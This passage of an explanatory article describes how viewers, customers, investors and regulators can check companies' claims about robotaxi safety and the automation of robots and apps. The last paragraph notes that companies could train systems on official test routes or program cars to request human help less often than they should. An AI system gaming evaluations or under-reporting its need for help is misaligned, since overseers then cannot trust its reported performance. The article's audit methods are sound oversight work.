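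Regulators can assess a fleet's safety sooner by counting injuries and crashes, which happen more often than deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet could demonstrate a 20% reduction in reported injuries in 161 million miles, and in reported crashes in 65 million. But people fail to report many minor crashes, so official figures make human drivers look safer than they are. A fleet could also reduce minor crashes without reducing fatal ones by the same proportion.

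Kalra and Paddock list other evidence that can supplement mileage, including simulation, accelerated testing, staged scenarios and limited pilot services. On a closed track, engineers can send a dummy pedestrian into the road a hundred times in a week, while a car in ordinary traffic might go years between such encounters. But staged and simulated tests include only the dangers somebody thought of. A pilot service exposes the cars to surprises while limiting how many people they can harm. Kalra and Paddock conclude that some uncertainty will remain even after such tests, and recommend rules that regulators can revise as the evidence grows.

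Autonomy takes much less data to test than safety, because human help is usually far more common than fatal crashes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one robotaxi trip in 100 involves an intervention, a tester would need 299 randomly chosen trips without one. Waymo's fleet could supply that many within hours, but the tester would need access to the logs to check for interventions.

### What each tester can do

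A viewer who has only a video can look for cuts, check for a stated playback speed and ask whether the setting was new to the robot. Dipam Patel, the Purdue researcher, told Ars Technica that a robot working in an environment for the first time is significantly more impressive than one repeating a task in the place where it learned it. These checks are free and take a few minutes, but a company can defeat them by leaving out the failed takes. Sergey Levine said in the same article that the real measure is "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" in real-world environments, which a video cannot replace.

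**A journalist or customer with the product** can run trials. For a shopping app, 30 purchases at $30 each would cost $900, and the buyer could return most of the goods. The tester should use ordinary accounts under names the company does not recognise, since Nate allegedly gave special treatment to investors' orders. The purchases should include small, unfamiliar shops and some orders at night. These trials will give a rough success rate and a useful set of response times, but they will not show how much of the work was automated, because a hidden worker can also complete an order perfectly. Former staff and contractors may know how much was automated, and job advertisements can show what kind of work the company is hiring people to do. A company could respond to such trials by flagging accounts that behave like testers, or by keeping enough workers on duty to answer every order quickly.

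A customer can test a home robot by choosing an ordinary chore, moving the objects and filming the whole attempt. Thirty ten-minute attempts, with five minutes to reset the room after each, would take seven and a half hours. Thirty attempts are enough to identify a robot that usually fails, but far too few to confirm a claim of 99% reliability. A customer can test a coding agent in the same way, and can also check whether the finished code is good enough to keep.

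**An investor** can ask for everything in the previous two groups and make access a condition of investing. The investor should choose a past month without warning, trace 100 orders from its raw logs, and compare the result with that month's payroll and contractor bills. Tracing the orders takes about 33 hours at 20 minutes each. Even if all these checks cost $50,000, that would be just over 1% of the $4 million that Investor A first put into Nate. The same fund invested another $5.4 million in the next round, according to the SEC.

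A company that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it by accepting only easy orders or moving people to a supplier's payroll. Results from a past month are harder to improve, though someone could still alter the records. The contract can therefore include a written statement of the automation rate that counts work by suppliers and contractors as human help. It can also give investors the right to recover their money if the statement is false, which gives the founder a reason to correct the figure before signing. Small investors may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, but they can ask whether the lead investor got them and what sample it examined.

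A regulator with legal powers can require logs and staffing records from every company in an industry, question employees under oath and inspect without notice. It can also impose one definition of a human intervention, so that companies' figures are comparable. This would cost more than any private test, because the regulator would need engineers who can read the logs, and small firms would need time to prepare them. Random audits would be cheaper than checking everything. A regulator might examine 300 trips from each robotaxi company every quarter and investigate further only if the sample contradicted the company's own report.

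Companies could still influence the results. They could train their systems on the official test route, or program their cars to request help less often than they should. Unannounced routes would make it harder to train for the test, as RoboDojo's hidden arrangements do for robots. Inspectors could check for missing help requests by reviewing recordings of trips on which the car made none and judging whether it should have. They should also visit the remote centre on a busy evening, compare the number of people at the desks with the number in the company's report, and watch what those people do.
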